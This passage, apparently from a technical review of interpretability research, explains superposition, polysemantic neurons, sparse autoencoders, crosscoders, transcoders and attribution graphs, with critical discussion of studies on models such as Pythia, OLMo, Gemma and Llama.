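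A negative bias can remove the remaining interference. If each vector's squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a lone feature of strength 1 gives an output of 1, and its neighbours give 0. But a lone feature of strength 0.5 then gives an output of only 0.28.

Elhage and colleagues also defined the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon, D is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so the five features' shares add up to exactly two dimensions. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

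Small differences between features can change the arrangement abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. In a language model, a feature of French grammar might therefore share space with one of Python syntax. Because co-occurrence influences the arrangement, different models may also mix the same features, so researchers can't identify polysemantic neurons just by looking for mixtures that vary from model to model.

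The toy model's compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so it has directions but no neurons. But if an MLP represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* also shows that a network can compute with features that share neurons, at least in simple cases such as taking absolute values. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a different toy model and treats the limited number of dimensions as a resource to divide among the features. Its map of when features share dimensions agrees with the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* in the main qualitative respects.

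### Why broad text should cause more overlap

According to the toy model, letting features overlap helps when a network has more useful features than dimensions and most of them are rarely active. A broad text corpus meets both conditions because it contains facts about vast numbers of people, places and subjects, almost none of which are relevant to any given token. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

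The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition meets neither condition. Its five frequencies need only ten of the 128 dimensions in its residual stream, and every sum depends on all five. Superposition would save such a network space it doesn't need, and the features would interfere with one another on every sum.

Pretraining on broad text should therefore produce more overlap than training on a single task. This is an inference from the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues did not measure it. They warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Most of their experiments also use independent features, whereas many features of real data tend to occur together or exclude each other.

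The same reasoning implies that a purpose-built model's small size can increase the overlap between its features. A five-layer model trained on children's stories has to represent fewer features than GPT-2-XL, but it also has fewer dimensions for them. Overlap depends on how rare the features are and how many there are relative to the number of dimensions, so a small model trained on broad text could have more overlap than a large one.

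### Mixed neurons by chance

A network can develop polysemantic neurons even if it has enough neurons to give every feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) traces this to the random weights at the start of training. By chance, one neuron initially responds slightly more strongly to dogs than the others do. Training strengthens this response, while a penalty that favours sparse activations removes the other neurons' weaker responses, until only that neuron represents dogs. The same neuron may also start with the strongest response to aeroplanes, in which case it can end up representing both.

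It is easy to estimate how often this happens. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. If both push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and training separates them. If they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU removes the interference, as it does for an opposite pair in the toy model, and nothing drives them apart. The directions are opposite half the time. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

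n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte et al. trained networks across this range and found counts close to these predictions. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number that are polysemantic.

The derivation assumes that no two features are ever active at once. If dogs and aeroplanes appeared together, their opposite effects on the neuron would cancel and the network would make an error, which training could correct. Unrelated features seldom coincide on a token, but some will in a corpus of billions of tokens. It is uncertain how many accidental mixtures would survive this correction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained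 models.

If a network mixes features because it has too few neurons, separating them means dropping some or accepting a higher loss, but if it mixes them by accident, a different initialization might separate them without raising the loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found some support for the accidental explanation. With a negative initial bias, many neurons became monosemantic without raising the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. This held for one simple task, decoding features, and monosemantic networks still did worse than polysemantic ones when features greatly outnumbered neurons.

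Looking at what a neuron responds to cannot show which explanation is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* states that a list of neuron labels does not show how many features a layer holds or how their directions are arranged. To show that a layer with m dimensions holds more than m features, researchers must recover more than m features from it with a stated method.

Even the count of polysemantic neurons may be too high. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that some neurons that seem to respond to several concepts may respond to one word with several meanings. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank might just detect the word "bank". A measure that counts concepts would label this neuron polysemantic even though it has a single, simple function. Earlier work found that a model's internal representations of words group by the word itself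 before they group by its sense.

### Overlap and the size of a model

If superposition lets a model represent more features, it should also affect how performance improves with model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using nearly the same toy model. They made some features much more common than others, as some words are in ordinary text, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay left most features without a direction. Replacing it with a term that pulled every feature's vector towards length 1 made the network represent all the features.

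With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores. This loss is proportional to their combined frequency, so how fast it falls with width m depends on how common the rarer features are. With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. This loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

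The 1/m comes from geometry. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

When ν is much larger than m, this bound is close to 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the interference, which is then about 1/m. For example, 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions must include two with an overlap of at least 0.031. In 4,000 dimensions the minimum overlap is 0.015, which makes the squared overlap about a quarter as large. A model can therefore hold far more features than dimensions with only slight interference between most pairs, provided few are active together.

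Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the vector that computes its logit as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size, such as the real unpredictability of text. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the 1 that the theory predicts.

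The overlap result is weaker evidence than it seems, because randomly chosen vectors in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. It shows that the token vectors share dimensions, as they must when tokens outnumber dimensions, but not that training arranged them well. The exponent of the loss is more informative, but most models in these families get deeper as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the loss due to limited width from that due to limited depth. They also did not study why language models have strong superposition, and tokens are only the simplest of the features a model represents.

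If the theory is right, overlap helps language models predict well. In the toy model, networks of the same width had lower loss when they had more superposition. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging superposition to improve the performance of small models, whereas someone training a model to be readable would try to reduce it. Widening a model can reduce overlap without giving up features, and in Steerling, a language model that routes its predictions through named concepts, those concepts do separate better at larger scale. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the theory from model size to the speed of training.

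### Following features through pretraining

Checkpoints make it possible to see how features change during pretraining. The obvious approach of training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes features hard to match. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that even SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features if their random seeds differ. A feature that appears to vanish between two checkpoints may only be missing from the second SAE's dictionary.

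A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through each checkpoint c and collected the activations x_c. The crosscoder combines them into one list of features f, from which it reconstructs the activations of every checkpoint:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

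Each feature thus has one strength per token, which all checkpoints share, and a separate direction for each checkpoint. If the direction has a length near zero at some checkpoint, the feature plays almost no part in the activations there. Training minimises

Σ_c |x_c − x̂_c|² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ |W_dec,i^c|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, or giving a feature a long direction vector at a checkpoint where reconstruction doesn't require it.

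Bayazit and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They tested whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. Accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then remained steady.

To find out which features mattered, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would shrink if they set a feature to zero. They did this for each checkpoint and divided by the total over the three. A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would matter most at the first checkpoint, and one with equal effects would have a share of one third at each. Some of the features they found were:

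| What the feature seems to detect | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

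Early in training, the model relied largely on particular words and word pieces, and later it relied more on grammatical categories. The 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints shared most of the important features, but many mattered at only one of the two. The model therefore kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had levelled off. The feature for "man" mattered early and late but hardly at all in between, so new features did not simply replace old ones.

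Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in OLMo-1B, another open model. In BLOOM-1B, which was trained on many languages, they found separate features for some functions in different languages after 6 billion tokens. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared considerably more of their most important features for number agreement. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, which the researchers attribute partly to those languages' more complex agreement rules.

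A model trained on six languages encounters more features than a model trained on one, but if it can merge six plural features into one, it needs fewer directions than adding up each language's features would suggest. Broad training may therefore increase overlap while also favouring general features that reduce the need for overlap.

The crosscoder results do not show which effect is larger. They track which features matter for one grammatical task and don't measure how far the features overlap or how many share a neuron. The labels involve some subjective judgement, the effects are estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation, and the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. The method takes fairly little compute at this scale, with a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model taking about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip.

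### Heads that take on more roles

The number of components that contribute to a task can also change during pretraining. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. They used 40 snapshots of the model, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model, trained on about 2,700 billion. For each token, they traced back from the output and kept the attention heads and MLPs whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

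The researchers sorted these components by how widely they contribute. A general component is active across whole sentences. Others contribute only to the answers for one kind of relation, such as capitals, or only to the answer for a single fact. OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and the number in use grew considerably:

| Role of attention head | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
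| Answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer for a single fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The final model's total also includes a few heads that specialise in the names of subjects and answers. Nearly 60 per cent of the heads were never active on these prompts.

Heads for single facts changed most. The overlap between those in the last snapshot and those in the final model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that heads often change roles. But about two thirds of training took place between that snapshot and the final model, so the overlap doesn't show how quickly the heads changed.

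The MLPs seemed much steadier, and most stayed general throughout. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be an artefact. They used a higher threshold for MLPs than for heads, and an MLP contains thousands of neurons, so it will look general even if every neuron is highly specialised. They lacked the computing resources to study single neurons. The study therefore shows that the model recruits more heads and that some of them specialise, but not whether individual neurons become more or less mixed.

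### Untrained networks as a control

Any claim about what pretraining adds needs a comparison with a network that has not been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several altered versions of the same models:

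- In one version, they kept the random weights that the model had before its first training step.
- In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that the input carried no consistent information.

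They then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 features from each SAE, using a method in which a language model predicts whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. The control scored close to chance, but the SAEs on randomised models often scored about as well as those on the trained model, especially at the larger sizes. Reconstruction metrics were often similar too.

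An untrained transformer processes the same word in much the same way each time. The word "violin" gets a random vector, and the random layers turn it into another vector that is still characteristic of "violin". An SAE can find that direction, and a language model will correctly describe the feature as "the word violin". The description's high score is accurate, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

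The size of the dictionary may explain why the gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the activations have dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so its dictionary has about 33,000 entries, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so its dictionary has about 262,000 entries, enough for several per token. Heap and colleagues also suspect that features become more specific, and so easier to describe, as dictionaries grow.

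They did find a measure that separates the models. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two tokens and high if it responds to many. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. One would expect this if training creates abstract features in the later layers, because a feature such as "plural nouns for people" has to respond to many different words. But entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. A feature that responds to unrelated words at random also scores high, and the control with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy throughout.

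More demanding tests start from a concept researchers have chosen in advance. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight measures for SAEs, includes one called sparse probing. For a concept such as positive sentiment, researchers find the SAE feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that feature alone. The classifier can only succeed if that feature tracks the concept well. A feature for the word "excellent" would miss most positive reviews, even if it is easy to describe. Karvonen and colleagues also found that better results on the usual measures of SAE quality don't reliably lead to better results on more practical tasks.

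Another approach is to examine the computation instead of the activations. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. They then calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. Since each SAE allows 32 active features, there are at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections for any token. Training penalises the total size of the Jacobian's entries, which favours SAEs in which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

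This worked much better on pretrained models than on models with random weights. The penalty was the same for both, so the difference must come from the weights. Pretraining seems to organise the MLPs so that a few features determine each result, and there is no reason to expect this in an untrained network. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary. It also covers only single MLPs, whereas a circuit usually spans many layers.

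A high automated interpretability score for an SAE on GPT-2 is evidence that GPT-2 learned the features only if an SAE on a randomised GPT-2 scores clearly lower. Claims about superposition need the same control. A model with 50,000 token vectors in 1,000 dimensions has overlapping directions before training starts, and a neuron with random weights responds to an arbitrary mixture of tokens. Neurons are therefore already mixed when pretraining begins, and pretraining changes which features they mix and may even reduce the mixing. The results on entropy and on Jacobians support the narrower claim that pretraining adds abstract features and organised connections between them.

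### Comparing broad and narrow training directly

None of these studies tests whether broad data cause more overlap than narrow data in the same architecture. Bayazit and colleagues, like Hakimi and colleagues, followed only models trained on broad text. Heap and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones. Zhou and colleagues kept the architecture fixed in their addition experiments but did not measure how much the models' features overlap. Researchers have also distilled a sparse layer into a dense one, but that changes the layer while keeping its function, and this question requires changing the data.

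A direct test would be to train one architecture on two corpora of the same length, such as general web text and Python code alone, with several random seeds for each. The comparison would use features that occur in both corpora, such as "inside a quotation", and measure how much else activates the neurons that represent them. This would be fairer than counting features per neuron, which would be misleading because the narrow corpus contains fewer features to find. The same measurement at the first training step would show how much mixing existed from the start.

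Two explanations predict more overlap after broad training, so observing it would not reveal the cause. In the toy model of superposition, overlap increases because there are more features to fit into the same space. In the account by Lecomte et al., it increases because the number of accidental mixtures grows with the square of the number of features. Widening the layer should have a different effect in each case. Mixed neurons should largely disappear once there are enough neurons for all the features if lack of room is the cause, but each doubling of the width should only halve their number if the cause is chance.

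## Interpreting a pretrained model after training

Researchers who use a pretrained model unchanged have to work with whatever overlap between features training left in it. They usually train an SAE on the model's activations. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

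An SAE doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. Even with an SAE on each side of an MLP, as in the work of Farnik and colleagues, thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between the two SAEs, so an input feature's effect on an output feature can depend on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE. If h is the input of an MLP, the transcoder computes

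z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training pushes an SAE's output towards h and the transcoder's output m̂ towards MLP(h), which the layer adds to the residual stream. In both cases, a penalty or a TopK rule keeps most entries of z at zero.

Each transcoder feature reads from the stream with one vector e (a row of W_enc) and writes to it with another vector d (a column of W_dec). Neurons do the same, but a transcoder usually has many more features than the MLP has neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Since components only add to the stream, a feature s in an early layer directly changes the input of a feature t in a later layer, at the same position, by

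z_s (d_s · e_t)

If s has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, s raises the input of t by 2. Apart from layer normalisation, the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Several MLPs in a row may write versions of the same feature. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every version becomes a feature of its own, and an explanation has to list them all. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer k is

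m̂_k = Σ_{j ≤ k} W_dec^{j→k} z_j + b_k

### An attribution graph for one prompt

Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with transcoders and build an attribution graph, which traces a prediction back to the input tokens that caused it. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building such graphs, the nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features, the output logits, and error nodes that represent whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

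Effects between different positions in the text have to pass through attention heads. To calculate them, researchers run the model on the prompt and then hold every nonlinear operation fixed, including the attention weights, at the values it took. What remains is linear. The strength of the connection from s to t, per unit of activation, is then

w = e_t · (J d_s)

where the matrix J describes how a change in the MLP output at s alters the MLP input at t, summed over all the linear paths between them.

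Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give a worked example in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Their prompt is `The opposite of "large" is "`, which the model should continue with "small". The model is a version of GPT-2 that they trained further to make its attention sparse, and the cross-layer transcoder has 24,576 features per layer.

On this prompt they identified 459 features. They kept the 82 that together accounted for 80 per cent of the contribution to the final logit, and the edges that accounted for 95 per cent of the total effect between nodes. When they grouped the remaining features by meaning, most fell into one of three clusters, for "opposite", "large" and bracketed text. The features for "large", at the fifth position of the prompt, connect directly to the output "small".

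### What the graph leaves out

The graph has a replacement score of 0.82, meaning that 82 per cent of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes only through features. The rest passes through error nodes, which have no description, so any step that lies in one is missing from the explanation.

Attention is a larger omission. The word "opposite" must affect the answer, since "large" alone is no reason to answer "small". But the direct edge from "large" to "small" does not explain why any head carried information between those two positions, because the calculation took the attention weights as given. Draye and colleagues had to analyse the heads separately, and found that features for "opposite" and "large" both influence the keys at "large", while features at the final position influence the queries. So "opposite" helps determine whether the heads carry the information at all.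 In ordinary GPT-2, more than forty heads contribute to this one connection, which makes the same analysis slow to carry out and hard to read.

Finally, the graph applies only to a single prompt, because another prompt activates other features and produces other attention weights, which change J. Even for the same prompt, the edges describe the effects of small changes around the values the model computed, and a large change may have a different effect. Researchers therefore check a graph by setting some of its features to new values in the model and observing the output. They would have to compare graphs for many prompts to claim that the model generally finds opposites this way.

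### What the second network costs

Using a pretrained model spares the researcher from training only if someone else has already trained the SAEs or transcoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a single SAE on 500 million tokens of text took about 12 hours on one A100 chip. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, each SAE had 73,728 features. Each feature needs two vectors of 2,304 numbers, so each SAE had 340 million weights. Training one such SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would take 13 days on the same chip. Together, the SAEs would have 8.8 billion weights, over three times as many as the model, and would fill 35 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

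Public collections are much larger, because they cover several places in each layer, several dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It reported using over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and storing about 20 pebibytes (some 22,500 terabytes) of activations on disk. Anyone can now download these SAEs, so other researchers don't have to repeat the work for the same models, but each new model needs its own SAEs.

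Cross-layer transcoders take even more compute to train, because every feature needs a separate writing vector for each later layer. Draye and colleagues trained one for GPT-2 that has about 1.7 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 124 million. They judged that training one for OLMo-7B would take too much compute, and the largest public one at the time was for a model with about 2 billion weights.

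### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

SAEs are expensive, so it matters whether they find the features a model uses. Heap and colleagues tested this by training an SAE normally on a randomised model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al.) left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

The first experiment used artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions, and some features were far more common than others. Four types of SAE were trained on this data, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct level of sparsity. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. Training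 rewards an SAE for reconstructing the data as a whole, and rare features contribute little to that.

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- Random directions. The vectors that features write with are random and stay fixed. Only the rest of the SAE can learn.
- Nearly random directions. These vectors may move during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
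- Random detectors. The vectors that features read with are random and stay fixed, so training can't choose what kind of input activates a feature.

They scored the SAEs on explained variance, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error, and on sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. A third test, causal editing, measures whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing others. They might move feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, and check that it still has Parisians speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts stay the same. For one type of SAE, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

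| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly random directions. With random detectors, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7.

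Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at another layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, with two types of SAE and two ways of drawing the random vectors. This gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. Each test had only three random seeds per SAE and could easily miss a small difference, so the other comparisons are not necessarily ties.

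By these counts, training made a detectable difference in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing, which fits poorly with the paper's summary that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones. The SAE with nearly random directions came closest, but its directions can change more than "nearly random" implies. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost any real feature is nearly perpendicular to a random vector. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

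The criticism of the tests is more convincing. An SAE with random detectors scored 0.64 where guessing gives 0.50, because among tens of thousands of random features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. Causal editing has a different weakness. An edit that did nothing would leave every other fact intact and score about 0.5, and at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence unless a handicapped SAE does clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues did not run this comparison on transcoders.

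### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because they believed that circuits made of neurons would be too large, and mix too many concepts, to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by treating the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. The output is a vector in the residual stream, where single coordinates need not mean anything. The neurons are the activations one step earlier, right after the nonlinear function. Using those activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

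The remaining gap came from the method for choosing neurons. Ablating each neuron to measure its effect would take too long, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. A common technique, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, but it becomes noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass and holds the nonlinear operations fixed, much as an attribution graph does. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

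Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers" it should prefer "like" to "likes". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. When they left about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons working normally and set the rest to their averages, the model kept almost its full preference for the right verb. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

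The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads work as usual and the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. A small set of neurons is also not necessarily a readable circuit. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and selected connections as well, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80 per cent of the behaviour.

They then took up an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 257 neurons had a sizeable effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 of them with informative descriptions, which another language model had written, and sorted them into the six groups that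 Lindsey and colleagues had found:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in sentences about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. Altering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

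The experiment shows that the model computes the state as an intermediate step towards the answer, and that a few neurons are responsible for this step. The match with Lindsey and colleagues is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and knew which groups to expect. The table also shows that the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. For example, a neuron for words ending in "un" helps produce the answer "Austin" here, although it isn't specific to that answer. A polysemantic neuron can have a clear role on one prompt and a different role on another.

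### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons do this well, what does a transcoder add? *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights, looking for features whose reading and writing vectors both closely match those of one neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7).

The neurons in these models differ slightly from the simple kind. Each one computes two dot products with the stream, g and u, and its activation is

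a = σ(g) u

Because u can be positive or negative, the activation can be too. The inputs that produce strongly positive activations are nearly unrelated to those that produce strongly negative ones, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. This may explain some reports of polysemantic neurons in recent models, because a researcher who ignores the activation's sign will see two meanings in one neuron.

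Features that copy a neuron make up a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. Early layers have few of them, but in later layers they account for over half of all feature activations in most of these models, and for 83 per cent in the largest Gemma model. Some of these features matter in known circuits. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and the transcoders contain copies of these neurons. Removing the copies' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

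The remaining features are less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Of these, copies of a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

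A dictionary thirty times larger contains only about twice as many stable features. The layer has 20,480 units if each neuron counts twice, so even a dictionary of a million features contains hardly more stable features than the layer has units. Training explains part of the instability, since in one of the two training set-ups many of the unstable features stayed close to the random vectors they started from.

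Attribution graphs derive their edges from sensitivities, meaning how the output responds to small changes in the input. Another test compares the transcoder's sensitivities with the MLP's on a given token. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two sets was only about 0.3. The features that copy neurons reached this value by themselves, while all the other features together reached 0.05. A transcoder can produce nearly the right output without responding to changes as the MLP does, so an edge between two features that don't match any neuron may describe the transcoder rather than the model.

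Transcoders still reconstruct the layer's output more accurately than neurons do. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model running on its most active neurons, with a small trained correction, predicts text more like the original model than one running on transcoders does. Transcoders are also better at picking out narrow concepts. For 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22, while the transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

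At their highest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over the whole range of activations they were noticeably harder to interpret. The evidence from both neuron studies therefore concerns the strongest activations. Weaker ones, which may also affect the output, remain largely unexplained. Still, at least for a model's later layers, researchers have good reason to try the neurons first, which requires no training.

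### Making attention sparse in a finished model

Researchers can also lightly retrain a finished model to make it easier to read, which is a middle option between leaving it alone and training a new one. Draye and colleagues do this for attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. They try to make each head connect as few pairs of tokens as possible without worsening the model's predictions.

Ordinary attention can't drop a connection completely, because softmax gives every earlier token a positive weight. Draye and colleagues add a gate for each pair of positions, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The gate from position i to position j is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are the head's query and key and σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The head then computes

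[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

where A is the table of gates and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A closed gate blocks the connection entirely. Since the rest of the formula is unchanged, the pretrained weights fit into the new model directly.

The expected number of open gates in a layer is the sum of their probabilities, E|A|. Training solves the problem

minimise Σ E|A_l| over all layers l, subject to L ≤ τ

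where L is the usual cross-entropy loss and τ is a limit chosen in advance. To enforce the limit, the researchers minimise

Σ E|A_l| + λ(L − τ)

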